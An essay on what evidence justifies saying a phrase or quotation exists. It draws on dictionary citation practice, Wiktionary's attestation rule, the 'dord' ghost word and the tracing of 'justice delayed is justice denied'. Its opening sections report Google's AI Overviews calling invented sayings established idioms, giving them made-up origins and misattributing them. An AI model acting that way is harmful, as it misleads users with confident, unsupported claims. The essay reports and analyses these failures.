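# What evidence an AI should have before saying that a phrase or quotation exists

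## What it means to say that a phrase or quotation exists

An existence claim is a statement that a word, phrase or quotation is real. "English has a proverb about rolling stones and moss" is an existence claim, while "It warns against restlessness" is a claim about meaning. Dictionary editors and quotation researchers make existence claims professionally and keep records to support them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI search, now make them too, often while answering a question about something else, and the reader seldom sees what the claim is based on.

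In April 2025, users found that Google's AI Overviews, a feature that prints a machine-written answer above the ordinary search results, explained sayings they had just invented. According to Tangermann, in *You Can't Lick a Badger Twice*, the author Meaghan Wilson-Anastasios was the first to notice that typing a made-up phrase followed by the word "meaning" could produce an explanation. On April 23 the historian Greg Jenner posted an example, "You can't lick a badger twice". The overview presented it as an idiom warning that someone who has fallen for a trick once is unlikely to fall for it again. It defined "lick" as "trick or deceive" and traced the badger to badger baiting, a real blood sport. Orland (2025), in *Google search's made-up AI explanations for sayings no one ever said, explained*, thought it likely that no one had said the sentence before the week it went viral.

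Orland also wrote a partial defence of the answer. An adult asked by a child what the badger sentence means would probably begin by admitting to never having heard it. If the child insisted, the adult would consider what "lick" might suggest, what badgers stand for, and which familiar sayings have the same shape. "Fool me once, shame on you" is similar, and the adult would end up with roughly the same interpretation as Google. The user had asked for a meaning, and Orland judged the attempt "not half bad". The system also handled other invented phrases well. It interpreted "you can't humble a tortoise" as a remark about how hard it is to intimidate someone of steady character.

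This is right, but it defends only the second half of the adult's reply. The overview left out the first half, the admission, and put the word "idiom" in its place. Its answer therefore combined an interpretation of the words, a claim that English speakers have this idiom, and an account of its origin. Only the interpretation is any good. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* attributed the failure to the assumption that the question referred to an established phrase. Orland, who complained of the system's "unearned confident tone", would hardly disagree. Orland's testing found one exception. For "when you see a tortoise, spin in a circle", Google replied that the phrase "doesn't have a widely recognized, specific meaning" and then offered some guesses. That answer interprets the phrase as freely as the badger answer did, but without falsely claiming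 that it is an established idiom.

A plausible interpretation is also not evidence that a phrase is established, because people can make sense of almost anything. *Shades of Zero* (2025), a study of how people and language models tell impossible events from inconceivable ones, quotes Noam Chomsky's 1965 observation that sentences that break the rules about which words sensibly go together "can often be interpreted metaphorically". If invented sayings can be interpreted about as often as real ones, finding an interpretation doesn't make a saying more likely to be real.

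### Four things "it exists" can mean

Someone who says that a phrase or quotation exists may mean that the words have occurred together somewhere, that some community uses them as an established expression, that a particular person said or wrote them, or that the wording is exact.

Occurrence is the easiest of these to prove, because it takes only one instance with a date and a place. The badger sentence has had that since Jenner's post, so in this sense the phrase does exist. An attestation is stricter, because it must be a recorded, datable and locatable instance of an expression in use. The news coverage that followed Jenner's post mentions the sentence but doesn't use it to warn anyone about a second deception, so even a large number of these stories may not contain an attestation.

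Whether an expression is established depends on whose speech is in question. In September 2024 Jeremy, the teenager in the American comic strip *Zits*, made up the idiom "had the radish" to see whether people would accept it. The linguist Arnold Zwicky (2024) reports in *This idiom has had the radish* that people in Vermont already used it. He quotes a dictionary entry that defines it as "to be no longer functional or useful" and marks it as local to Vermont. The Vermont newspaper Seven Days had passed a native's question about the expression to Wolfgang Mieder, a scholar of proverbs at the University of Vermont, who recognised it but could not say where it came from. Zwicky concludes that the Vermont idiom and Jeremy's are unrelated. A reader in Ohio, where Jeremy lives, who had never met the phrase would have had good reason to call it an invention, but would have been wrong about Vermont.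 The meaning is also hard to guess from the words, since nothing about a radish suggests a worn-out machine.

A single instance cannot establish this kind of claim. It requires evidence that several people use the phrase without copying one another or a common source, and that they expect listeners to understand it. Dictionary editors have rules for how much of this evidence is enough, and there was apparently none for the badger sentence of April 2025.

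Authorship needs a different kind of proof, because repetition, however widespread, cannot show who began a line. After *WIRED* magazine printed "a loose dog won't surf" among its examples of made-up idioms, Zwicky, in *Hallucinated proverbs*, reported typing the phrase into Google. The AI overview now cited the *WIRED* article and described the saying as an idiom "invented by Google AI Overviews". The phrase and the cited source were both real by then, but the overview named the wrong originator. Zwicky credits the *WIRED* writer, Brian Barrett, which also goes slightly beyond the evidence, since Barrett does not say who made the phrase up in the passage Zwicky quotes. Settling the question would take provenance, a documented chain from the words back to the person or text they came from. Orland found cruder failures of the same kind. Google placed "a dog never dances before sunset" in the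 film *Before Sunrise*, which does not contain it. Checking that requires the film or its script, because more web pages repeating the line would not show that it was in the film.

A phrase can be nearly right and still fail on exact wording. Persian has a proverb, "The moon won't stay behind the clouds." *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a test of how language models handle Persian idioms and proverbs, changes the moon to the sun and counts the result as a fake. The altered sentence is grammatical and makes sense, but it isn't the proverb. In a quotation, a small error can do more damage by reversing the meaning. An unsigned web article, *Google's AI Overviews goes viral again for hallucinating fake idiom meanings*, gives the badger answer as "you can trick or deceive someone a second time", where Orland and Tangermann both print "can't". The source and nearly all the words are right, so catching the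 error takes a letter-by-letter comparison with the original.

Some of these claims imply others. If a phrase is an established expression, or if a person wrote or said it, then it must have occurred. But a phrase can occur without being established, or without a person having written or said it. An established expression also need not have a known author, as with the idiom Vermonters share. The surfing dog phrase does have an author, probably Barrett, but no community uses it.

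### How a language model comes to make these claims

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

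Here t₁ is the first token, and the upright bar means "given". The probabilities come from the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts a huge body of text well. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes this for the general public as learning patterns from data and using them to create something new. An invented proverb with the rhythm of a real one can fit those patterns well, and the formula includes no step for checking whether anyone has ever said it. Orland notes that the model has no master list of idioms to consult.

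Systems usually pick tokens with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. A commenter on Zwicky's post asked Google twice about "You can't get a song out of Mitzi". In the first answer, the saying referred to a stubborn person and came from the supposed meaning of the name Mitzi. In the second, it referred to a quiet person and was "a common idiom" with no specific origin.

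When a model answers from its parameters alone, it is recalling its training. The answer may be correct, and occasionally it reproduces a text word for word, but the model has not consulted any document. With retrieval, software first fetches documents and adds them to the model's input along with the question. AI Overviews use retrieval. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes a customised version of Google's Gemini model that works alongside the company's search ranking and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts. Google's guide for website owners also describes "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related searches and draws on the results of them all. Related searches about a badger saying might turn up pages on badger baiting, but it is not known what the system fetched for Jenner.

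Google's guide also uses "grounding" to mean answering from retrieved pages. The word is more useful if reserved for tying a statement to an identified text that supports it. Retrieval makes that possible but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a page about badger baiting supports the statement that the sport existed, but no page could have supported the statement that the saying came from it.

Between March 13 and April 21, 2026, Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches on Google, split the resulting overviews into 98,020 separate statements, and compared each statement with the pages its overview cited. They found that 11.0% of the statements were unsupported. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1%, and the source text that the researchers could retrieve did not address another 7.0%. Trending searches concern topics that many people are writing about, whereas an invented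 proverb has no pages to support it, so these figures are weak evidence of how the system handles one.

A model's confident false statements are commonly called hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines them as plausible but incorrect statements that a model produces "instead of admitting uncertainty", and attributes them to training and grading methods that reward guessing over admitting ignorance. By that definition, the claim that the badger sentence was an idiom was a hallucination, but the interpretation of the sentence arguably was not.

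Google had anticipated this problem. Its blog post *AI Overviews* (May 2024) announced better detection of nonsensical queries that should not trigger an overview. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), published a month before the badger phrase went viral, stated that overviews generally don't hallucinate in the ways other language models might, because Google designed them to show only what good web results support. It also reported improvements meant to keep overviews off "data voids", searches for which the web holds little good material, such as nonsensical ones. Google still showed an explanation of the badger phrase. It then told Android Authority, as reported in *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025), that on "false premise" searches its systems look for the most relevant results in the limited content available, and that an overview will sometimes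 appear "to provide helpful context". The site's reporter had tried other invented phrases and found an explanation on the same results page as a notice that Google had no results for the exact string. An empty search does not prove that a phrase is fake, but it was the most relevant fact Google had, and the explanation did not reflect it.

### The badger question in late 2026

Nobody seems to have published a dated re-test of the badger sentence from the last months of 2026, so we have to rely on related evidence. Google has certainly replaced the system it used in April 2025. On January 28, 2026, Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 3 Powering Google AI Overviews Globally* (2026) reported that Google had made Gemini 3 the default model for AI Overviews worldwide.

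The newer system also had trouble with phrases. *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (Mehta, June 15, 2026) describes a user who had apparently searched for "you mean a lot to me" and got a reply that read like flirting. The user was mentioning the phrase, but the overview answered as though the user were using it.

In the most recent observation, from October 12, 2026, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* that Google often shows an overview even when it can match no web page to the query. For one string of gibberish, the overview fairly suggested a typo or "random keyboard input". Schwartz still complained that AI will rarely admit to not knowing. Gibberish is an easier case than the badger sentence, because a sentence made of ordinary English words doesn't look like a typo.

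Published tests of chatbots are less thorough. Tom's Guide's *I invented a fake idiom to test AI chatbots* describes asking three chatbots one question about the invented idiom "I've got ketchup in my pocket and mustard up my sleeve". The article gives no date or model versions. ChatGPT gave the idiom a meaning and said it had a following among "Gen Z users". Gemini said it was not a standard idiom, then interpreted it as a joke on having an ace up one's sleeve. Claude said it was not an established expression and declined to define it. The reporter preferred Claude's refusal, but Gemini's answer looks at least as good, because it told the user that the idiom was not standard and still offered a possible meaning.

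The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* covers a larger test called BullshitBench. Before the third quarter of 2025, models from every vendor accepted nonsensical prompts at least half the time. Towards the end of that year, Anthropic's Claude models began to object more than 70% of the time and then more than 90%, while GPT and Gemini models objected less often. According to Arena, the second version of the test has 100 questions from software, finance, law, medicine and physics, and three language models grade the answers, agreeing roughly 80% of the time. One of the graders is a Claude model. Objecting to a senseless question about finance is a slightly different skill from doubting a well-formed proverb. Anthropic has also released successors to the Claude models that did best, the 4.5 and 4.6 series.

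A fair repeat of Jenner's experiment needs a saying that nobody has published yet. The badger sentence probably appeared nowhere on the web in April 2025, but news articles have since covered it. A system with retrieval can now find those articles and repeat that the phrase is a fake, as Google's system partly did with the surfing dog.

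## How dictionaries establish that an expression is in use

Dictionary editors count citations, which have a fixed form, rather than every appearance of a string of words. An editor checking whether English has an idiom about licking badgers could have collected every news story about Greg Jenner's post and still had no citation for it.

At Merriam-Webster, the American dictionary publisher, each citation consists of the word, an example of it in context, and bibliographic information about the source. The company began its files in the 1880s and keeps the passages both in a computer system and on three-by-five-inch paper slips, hence the name "citation slip". Volunteer readers for the Oxford English Dictionary (OED) copied their quotations onto slightly larger slips. They had to give details such as the work's date, edition, title and author, according to Examining the OED's *Glossary*,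 a guide to the dictionary's terms.

An attestation combines a passage with details of its source. The passage shows that someone used the word and gives some idea of what they meant by it. The source details give the date and let other people check the quotation. If those details are wrong, the attestation loses most of its value, as happened with "roger", an old slang word for the penis. The first edition of the OED cited Urquhart's 1653 translation of Rabelais for it and, out of prudery, left out the words of the quotation. Readers therefore had neither a passage to search for nor the right book to search in. Language Hat's *Rechecking Citations at the OED* describes how the editors of the third edition finally traced the quotation to a different translation, by Motteux, from 1694.

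### From first sighting to entry

Most Merriam-Webster editors spend an hour or two a day reading books, newspapers, magazines and electronic publications, and marking any word, meaning or spelling that looks new. Each marked passage becomes a citation, and Merriam-Webster's *How a Word Gets Into the Dictionary* gives the total as nearly 17 million. A definer later reads the citations for a short stretch of the alphabet, such as gri- to gro-, and decides which existing entries to keep, revise or drop, and which words to add. Senior colleagues review the decision, but no committee votes on it.

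Definers look for frequent, widespread and meaningful use. "Frequent" means that people go on using the word over time, so a word that is popular only briefly fails. "Widespread" usually means that people use it across industries or regions, so that an average adult is likely to come across it. "Meaningful" means that people use it to say something, and some famous words fail this test.

Editors may leave out a word even when they have many citations for it. Many passages show too little about a word's meaning to help anyone define it, and the editors may reject a word if all its citations come from one source or from specialists in one field. They can also waive the usual requirement that citations span a number of years, as they did for "AIDS" in the 1980s because the word became common so quickly and was clearly going to last.

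The OED works in much the same way but more slowly. Katherine Connor Martin, then its head of U.S. dictionaries, told Longreads in 2017 that a new word needs widespread evidence in a variety of sources over a significant period. Candidates come from the editors' own observation, suggestions from the public, a reading programme and computer analysis of texts. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Here's How the Oxford English Dictionary Chooses New Words*, Jonathan Dent of the new words team says the traditional wait is ten years, with exceptions such as "livermorium", a chemical element named in 2012. The OED waits longer because its purpose is different. Columbia Journalism Review's *Without revisions, dictionaries die* explains that Merriam-Webster concentrates on current vocabulary, while the OED is a historical record. Words without enough evidence for the OED go on a watch list.

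The OED also has a test that matters a good deal for sayings. Today I Found Out's *Do Words Get Removed from a Dictionary When People Stop Using Them?* quotes the OED's editors as looking for a word "unselfconsciously used with the expectation of being understood". In practice, they look for passages that don't explain the word. A journalist who writes "floordrobe" and then explains that it means a heap of clothes on the floor evidently doubts that readers know the word, so a use without an explanation is better evidence that it is established.

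Since mid-2026, a language model has played a small part in this work. *What's new in the Oxford English Dictionary?* (Oxford University Press, 2026) announced an AI Quotations Finder, a trial tool that supplies extra examples for some entries. According to the announcement, the model interprets candidate quotations from EarlyPrint, an existing corpus, and assigns each to the matching sense of a word. Under that design, the model only sorts quotations already in the corpus, so the error to worry about is a real quotation filed under the wrong sense.

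### Wiktionary's rule, clause by clause

Wiktionary, a dictionary that volunteers write online, has the most explicit rule of the three because anyone may add or challenge a word, so it can't leave as much to trained judgement as professional editors can. Under its criteria for inclusion, a term counts as attested if it is in clearly widespread use. Failing that, editors must find at least three independent uses that convey its meaning, in durably archived media, with at least a year between the earliest and the latest. Wiktionary's *End date for Usenet's durably archived status* (2024) records that editors adopted this wording in March 2024 by 22 votes to none. Any substantial change takes another vote, so it is worth checking the latest text before relying on the details.

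The provision for clearly widespread use prevents false rejections and saves editors from having to find three dated quotations for a word like "door". But it relies on an editor's assertion, so Wiktionary limits it. According to the instructions in Wiktionary's *Requests for verification/Non-English*, others will probably ignore a claim of widespread use if it isn't obviously correct or if several editors dispute it. The person defending the term then has to produce the quotations.

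"Conveying meaning" requires people to use a phrase to say something, rather than only mention it by talking about the phrase itself. The sentence "The word 'foo' has three letters" mentions "foo" but gives no sign that anyone has ever meant anything by it. Wiktionary's editors also discount raw word lists, definitions on their own, and invented examples. They accept a sentence from an account of a sailing race in which the crew "raised the jib" and the writer explains in brackets what a jib is, because the writer is still using the word to report what the crew did.

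By the same reasoning, Wiktionary's *References* doesn't count other dictionaries' entries as uses. An entry is only a report that evidence exists, and it may be mistaken. Even a great dictionary's example sentences can be unusable as evidence that a word is in use. James Murray, the OED's first editor, sometimes made up a quotation when he had no satisfactory real one, and marked it "Mod." for "modern". For "arrival", which was a real word, he wrote "The new arrival is a little daughter" just after his wife had given birth to one.

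Requiring three uses protects against accidents such as a misprint, a private joke or a writer's slip, which are much less likely to occur three times if the uses are independent. Two uses are independent when neither derives from the other and they have no common source. Wiktionary applies a cruder test. It generally counts two uses as independent if they are different sentences by different people, unless one quotes the other nearly word for word or both quote or translate the same original. Two reporters who each reworded the same press release could pass this test even though their uses share a source.

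The instances of a word have to be independent, meaning that each speaker chose to use it in a sentence of their own, expecting to be understood. The speakers need not have learned the word independently, since everyone who says "humblebrag" learned it from somebody.

Durable archiving lets someone check the evidence years later. Books and magazines qualify, as do recordings if their origin is verifiable and an archive keeps them. Other online sources may count if editors agree after at least two weeks of discussion. Until 2024 Wiktionary gave special status to Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web, because Google archived its messages. Google stopped archiving new ones on February 22, 2024, and Wiktionary now accepts only messages posted before that date. One editor abstained from the vote, doubting that any institution can be trusted to keep digital-only material for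 centuries. That worry seems fair, given that Google had just stopped archiving new Usenet messages.

The one-year requirement filters out words that people use only briefly. Wiktionary calls this figure "somewhat arbitrary" but says it works well in practice. It exempts "hot words", whose durable sources all date from the past two years, but they must meet every other condition and editors can still challenge them. The criteria don't include a calculation behind the number three either. Both figures are conventions that volunteers have found workable, and neither has a known error rate.

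Three durable citations would be impossible to find for words in most of the world's languages, so Wiktionary applies its full rule only to languages that are well documented on the internet. For other living spoken languages, one use is enough. One mention is also enough, presumably because a linguist's word list may be the only written record. For extinct languages, the minimum is one mention, or one use in a source from the time.

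Wiktionary's *Languages with limited documentation* (2012) points out that people could abuse this exception by posting an invented word on Usenet and then citing the post. With fewer citations to compare, an entry depends mostly on the quality of its source, so the editors of each language must keep a list of materials they trust to support an entry on a single mention. Every such entry must also name its source and carry a notice that the evidence is thin.

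### An entry threshold is not a threshold for existence

All of these rules determine which words go into a dictionary, not which words are real. Merriam-Webster says on its help pages that the words left out "are as real as those that gain entry". It adds that buzzwords and teenage slang that came and went did exist but did not endure.

Merriam-Webster requires more citations for its Collegiate dictionary, which is short of space, than for its big unabridged one. According to a Collins editor quoted in World Wide Words' *Getting a word into dictionaries*, a word generally needs more hits in the company's corpus to get into a smaller dictionary. The same word, on the same evidence, can therefore be in one dictionary and missing from another by the same publisher, so its absence from one dictionary doesn't show that it isn't in use.

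The wait for a dictionary entry can also be very long. In June 2026 the OED added "au contraire", which its editors had found in English as far back as 1697. Martin could name the inventor of "on fleek" (Kayla Newman), the year (2014), and the video that spread it. Within months the phrase was in use all over the English-speaking world, but the OED still had no entry for it in 2017.

In addition to evidence of use, Wiktionary generally requires a phrase to be idiomatic, meaning that its full sense isn't easy to work out from its parts. "Red herring" qualifies, but "this is a door" doesn't, however many people have said it.

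Of Merriam-Webster's three criteria, frequency and spread measure how useful an entry would be to the general reader, and meaningful use determines whether there is a word to enter at all. The company calls words confined to a region, a profession or a family "perfectly good words", but says that a long word nobody uses for its meaning "isn't actually a word by these standards". A claim that an expression exists therefore needs evidence of use, and a claim about a larger community needs more of it. For example, "Some Vermonters say that a worn-out machine has had the radish" needs much less evidence than "English speakers say it".

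### Hard cases

One good quotation proves that a writer used a word and meant something by it, but not that anyone else adopted it. The OED has never treated words with only one known example consistently. Wordsworth (2010), in *Mind your language*, quotes the dictionary on the thousands of these words held in its files, including "abrasure", which has lacked a second example since 1827. Yet the OED has also entered thousands of words from a single quotation.

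The Life of Words' *Acrasial Philogamy* puts the number in the 1989 edition of the OED at about 42,000. Its title comes from a phrase in a novel by Sylvester Judd. The OED entered "acrasial" (ill-regulated) on the evidence of Judd's sentence but left out "philogamy", the word next to it, which had the same support.

Many words that the *Oxford English Dictionary* once recorded with a single quotation have since been found in other sources. In *OED Online's Single-Quotation Entries*, Goodland examined the entries from R to REZ, 1,410 of which had only one quotation in the 1989 edition. After the editors searched the large text databases that had since become available, only 456 of those entries still had one quotation, so 68% had gained at least one more.

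This is good evidence that a count of one often reflects how hard people have looked. It is weaker evidence that the words were in continuous use. As Goodland notes, people can coin the same word many times without knowing of one another, and this seems especially likely in a stretch of the alphabet full of words beginning with re-. A commenter on The Life of Words gives the example of "gypsic", which one author invented for a scale of rock hardness that nobody else adopted. Soil scientists later invented it again for soils containing gypsum.

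The OED did well to label words for which it had little or no evidence of use. Examining the OED's *Seward and hapax legomena* quotes Murray's 1888 explanation of the mark "rare", which was followed by a small 1 if the editors knew of one use in context and a small 0 if they knew of none. The OED gave a 1 to "wealsman", which it has only from Shakespeare's *Coriolanus*, and a 0 to "implank", which it has only from a dictionary of 1611. According to the same source, the OED has lately been replacing the 0 with a plain statement that the word is apparently attested only in dictionaries or glossaries. That statement is more useful to a reader than simply being told that something is or isn't a word.

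A word can also be possible without anyone having used it. Wordsworth (2019) observes that there is hardly a limit to the words that could take -ism or -ity. Mary O'Neill, then editor-in-chief of Chambers Dictionaries, told World Wide Words that Chambers doesn't enter words "just because they are etymologically plausible". The plausibility of a word, or of a saying built on a familiar pattern, shows only that speakers would understand it if someone used it.

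Wordsworth describes "numskullity" as unattested since Jeremy Bentham used it in 1779, "until now, that is", jokingly counting the column as a new instance. The column doesn't count under Wiktionary's rule, because it only mentions the word rather than using it.

The famously long word fails for the same reason on a much larger scale. Merriam-Webster, which doesn't name it, says that people cite it only as an example of a very long word and never to mean what it seems to describe. It may have appeared thousands of times, independently, in durable books over many decades, but none of those appearances counts as a use. A search engine's hit count would therefore be badly misleading, and this case shows the difference between attestation and frequency most clearly.

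Everyone in a family may use a saying that has never been recorded. In Merriam-Webster's terms, such a saying is as real as any other expression. Wiktionary would exclude it, though it could conceivably qualify if three relatives each published a sentence using it. An outsider who has only the family's word for the saying can reasonably decline to call it an English proverb, but has no grounds for saying that the family made it up.

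Jenner and the reporters mentioned the badger sentence without using it, and Google's overview only defined it. Wiktionary's editors discount commentary, definitions standing alone and invented examples. On the evidence from April 2025, the sentence had a date, a place and many mentions, but no attested use as an idiom.

People could have started using the phrase since then. If a football writer reported that the defence fell for the short corner before half-time, "but you can't lick a badger twice", that would be a use. Three such sentences by different writers in durable media would meet Wiktionary's required number of uses. They might not have to span a year, because the exemption for hot words covers a phrase whose sources all date from the past two years.

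Jokes about Google would be harder to judge, because a columnist who applied the sentence to the company's next blunder would be relying on readers to remember the last one. For words from fictional universes, Wiktionary asks for citations that don't depend on reference to that universe, and it would be sensible to do the same here. The OED's test of unselfconscious use would probably exclude such jokes too.

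Unless somebody produces uses that meet a dictionary's criteria, this is just a sentence people quote as an example of a search engine's mistake. If it does catch on as an idiom, its meaning will have come from Google's software, but the overview's claim will still have been false on the day Jenner posted it.

### "Dord"

The second edition of Webster's New International Dictionary, published in 1934, defined "dord" as density in physics and chemistry (p. 771). No physicist or chemist had ever used the word, and it is now known as a ghost word. W. W. Skeat, a scholar of early English, coined that term in 1886 for words with "no real existence" that get into the record through the blunders of printers, scribes or editors.

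Merriam-Webster's *How a Ghost Word Appeared in the Dictionary* tells the story from the surviving slips. On July 31, 1931, one of the company's chemistry consultants prepared a slip reading "D or d" to show that the letter, capital or small, can stand for density. The earlier edition had mixed abbreviations with ordinary words. Snopes explains that the new one was to collect them in a separate section at the back, but this slip ended up among the words.

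House style required editors to leave spaces between the letters of every headword for stress and syllable marks, so "D or d" looked like a four-letter word with one space missing. Someone drew a wavy line under all four letters to mark them for bold type, and the pronunciation editor added a pronunciation. Nobody knows how the etymologist missed the error.

The slip had a headword and a meaning but no passage and no source, so it was never a citation. Each person who handled it added the detail that their job required, which made the entry look more like the others. Emily Brewster, who presents the company's account, says it is hard to sneak in a fake because so many people see each definition. Several people saw this one, but they all worked from the same slip, so their agreement added no evidence that the word was in use.

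According to Smithsonian Magazine, an editor noticed the entry on February 28, 1939, became suspicious and looked for the word's origins. The entry had no etymology, and the files held no example of anyone using the word. The editor wrote a correction slip marked "Imperative, urgent!" Accounts differ on when the correction appeared in print. Brewster dates the change to 1947, while Philip Gove, who edited the next edition, wrote that corrected copies began to appear in 1940.

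A request for the evidence behind the entry for "dord" exposed the error. Checking more dictionaries is a poor substitute for checking that evidence, since dictionaries borrow from one another. Goodland found that the OED's first editors included words whose only support was seventeenth-century dictionaries, and suspects that the compilers of those dictionaries made some of the words up. Wiktionary's *English dictionary-only terms* lists words that appear in at least two general dictionaries but have no more than two attested uses.

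The OED has itself included ghost words. Goodland left "reciprocalty" out of the count of single-quotation words because the dictionary now explains it as a typesetter's error for "reciprocall tye" in several seventeenth-century editions of Robert Burton's *The Anatomy of Melancholy*. The word still has an entry, with that note, so finding a word in the OED does not prove that any writer meant to use it, and the reader still has to check the evidence in the entry.

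## How quotation researchers establish who said what

A phrase can get into Wiktionary if three independent writers have each used it in print, but repetition, however widespread, can't show that Mark Twain said a line. A claim about a quotation attributes words to one person, so it needs a speaker, an occasion on which that person spoke or wrote, the wording used then, and provenance linking that occasion to the copy in front of the reader. Researchers need the occasion to know where to look for the words, and without provenance the reader has to trust whoever made the attribution.

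According to a London Review of Books review of *The New Yale Book of Quotations*, the word "quotation" before about 1600 usually meant a reference, either a page number or a chapter and verse, and only later came to mean the words found there. Modern quotation researchers still insist on the reference. Fred Shapiro, a law librarian at Yale, edits the Yale book. A writer with a doctorate in computer science, who uses the pen name Garson O'Toole, runs the website Quote Investigator, which had covered more than 2,100 quotations by June 2023. Both post their finds to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, where other members check them and quite often find earlier uses.

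### Tracing a line back

Researchers start by guessing how else people might have worded the line, since earlier versions may use different words. *Adage: Always verify your quotations* (O'Toole, 2022) traces a scholars' maxim usually credited to Martin Routh, an Oxford college president. The student who received the advice remembered the phrase as "verifying your references". A search for "references" would have missed the earliest versions O'Toole found, from 1850 and the 1860s, which all use "quotations".

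The researcher then looks for the earliest reliably dated instance, searching many collections because none holds everything. In *Serenity Prayer Query*, Shapiro lists sixteen databases already searched for one prayer and asks whether anyone knows of more obscure ones, such as a colleague's database of publications about magic. Finding an earlier instance than any previously known is called antedating. Some apparent antedatings occur because a database has the wrong date for a volume, which is why Morris (2022), in *A good walk spoiled*, labelled one find "possibly 1901" and warned readers about Google's dating.

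The next step is to see the original page. Google Books often shows only a "snippet", a few lines of the page. When Goranson (2010), in *1938 (?) attribution of Courage/Serenity prayer to R. Niebuhr*, found a promising snippet, he called it "unconfirmed on paper" and sent for the volume. Shapiro (2010) replied under the same title that he had already checked it in print. Sara Bader, founder of the quotation site Quotenik, checks quotations against library books, and in CMOS Shop Talk's *Quotenik founder Sara Bader talks about quotes* (2013) she mentions finding words added or missing. Each citation on O'Toole's site ends with a note of how he checked it, and Quote Investigator's *About* explains that "verified with hardcopy" means he obtained the book or periodical itself.

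Once researchers have a date and a text, they compare them with the supposed author's life. Shapiro told GOOD magazine that it is a red flag if the quotation doesn't appear in newspapers from that person's lifetime, although the strength of that sign depends on how much of the record the search covered. Biographical details can also help. In one joke credited to Twain, the speaker says he thought his father ignorant when he was fourteen, and was astonished at twenty-one by how much the old man had learned. Twain's father died when Twain was eleven. GOOD treats this as disproof, which is a little strong, since a humorist may invent a father, but the early death does rule out the line as autobiography.

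Finally, researchers state a conclusion and how confident they are in it. Shapiro once put the chance that the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr wrote the Serenity Prayer at 80 percent, "but it's not 100 percent", according to Religion News Service's *Scholar changes view, says Niebuhr probably wrote `Serenity Prayer'* (2009). Quote Investigator likewise describes its answers as approximate and open to improvement, and many of its articles carry an update history.

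### "Justice delayed is justice denied"

In *You can quote them*, a column for Yale's alumni magazine, Shapiro checked two reference books for this saying. *The Oxford Dictionary of Quotations* listed it as a "late twentieth-century saying". *The Oxford Dictionary of Proverbs*, which gives dated citations for its entries, had no citation earlier than a 1999 Nairobi newspaper.

Within a few minutes of searching two databases of old newspapers, Shapiro found reports of a speech that William Gladstone, the Liberal leader, gave in the House of Commons on March 16, 1868. Gladstone said that his party would disestablish the Church of Ireland, and ended by saying that "justice delayed is justice denied". Crediting him with the line would have seemed reasonable at that point, because Shapiro had a famous speaker, a precise date and several press reports.

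Shapiro then searched Sabin Americana, a collection of older works about the Americas, and found the same words in the *Louisiana Law Journal* for April 1842. The author, J. E. Morse, was arguing for quicker criminal trials. "If in civil matters 'justice delayed is justice denied,'" Morse wrote, then late punishment in criminal cases is worse than useless. The proverb dictionary's first date was therefore 157 years too late, and Gladstone was at least 26 years too late to have coined the saying.

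Morse's quotation marks matter as much as the date, because they present the words as borrowed. Shapiro concluded that the saying was a proverb from the early nineteenth century or before, and that Gladstone's speech had popularised it. The marks alone don't quite establish that, since Morse could have been quoting a particular judge or book that nobody has traced. Better support comes from near-misses in wording. A reader, Edward Conklin, sent several to Shapiro, who printed them in a later instalment of *You can quote them*. O'Toole listed others in *Quote: Justice delayed is justice denied* (O'Toole, 2010). The main ones, together with Shapiro's own finds, are these:

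| Date | Where it appeared | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1661 | John Godolphin, a book on admiralty law | "To deny or delay Justice is Injustice" |
| 1693 | William Penn, *Some Fruits of Solitude* | "To delay justice, is injustice" |
| 1815 | George Dillwyn, a book of aphorisms for schools | "Justice delayed is little better than justice denied" |
| 1832 | *American Jurist*, Boston | Delay is "often almost as injurious in its consequences" as denial |
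| 1838 | *The Literary Gazette*, London | "justice delayed was as bad as justice denied" |
| 1842 | *Louisiana Law Journal* | The modern wording, in quotation marks |
| 1849 | J. Westland Marston, a verse tragedy | "Justice delayed is half denied" |
| 1868 | Gladstone in the House of Commons | The modern wording |

The 1838 instance is the most useful for deciding whether this was a proverb. Its wording differs slightly, but the editors say they had heard it as a "legal axiom", so people were already saying something very close to it four years before Morse wrote. Penn introduced the older form with "Our law says well", so he didn't claim to have coined it either. The idea goes back at least to Magna Carta, which promised in 1215 not to deny or delay justice to anyone.

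O'Toole's list lacks the 1842 article. It goes from 1849 to 1868 and ends with the remark that Gladstone finally "gets it right". All the instances O'Toole added that are dated between 1815 and 1849 link to Google Books, whereas Shapiro's came from a collection that libraries subscribe to. Two competent people could therefore name different first users of the same saying in good faith, depending on what each could search.

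There is good evidence that Gladstone said "justice delayed is justice denied", but he did not coin the saying. A reference book that prints only "Gladstone, 1868" leaves it unclear whether he coined the saying or only used it.

### Why the famous get the credit

Misattribution is crediting a real quotation to someone who did not originate it, and the credit tends to move to someone more famous. Shapiro calls people like Twain "quote magnets", and the British broadcaster Nigel Rees calls the process "Churchillian drift". According to GOOD, Rees coined the term in 1983 for a joke about a singer having Van Gogh's ear for music. The director Billy Wilder had made the joke about an actor called Cliff Osmond, but in the version that reached Rees, the speaker was Orson Welles and the target was the pop star Donny Osmond, both more famous than the men they replaced.

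In Michigan Public's *'Hemingway Didn't Say That' (And Neither Did Twain Or Kafka)*, O'Toole explains Twain's share of misattributed quotations by saying that people are ready to laugh at a line once they hear it is Twain's. One person calls a joke Twain-like, and the next says it is by Twain. In MEL Magazine, O'Toole lists other causes of misattribution, including confusion between people with similar names, film lines that a viewer credits to the historical figure on screen, and "capture", where a famous person repeats an existing saying and later gets the credit. The attribution of "justice delayed" to Gladstone looks like an example of capture.

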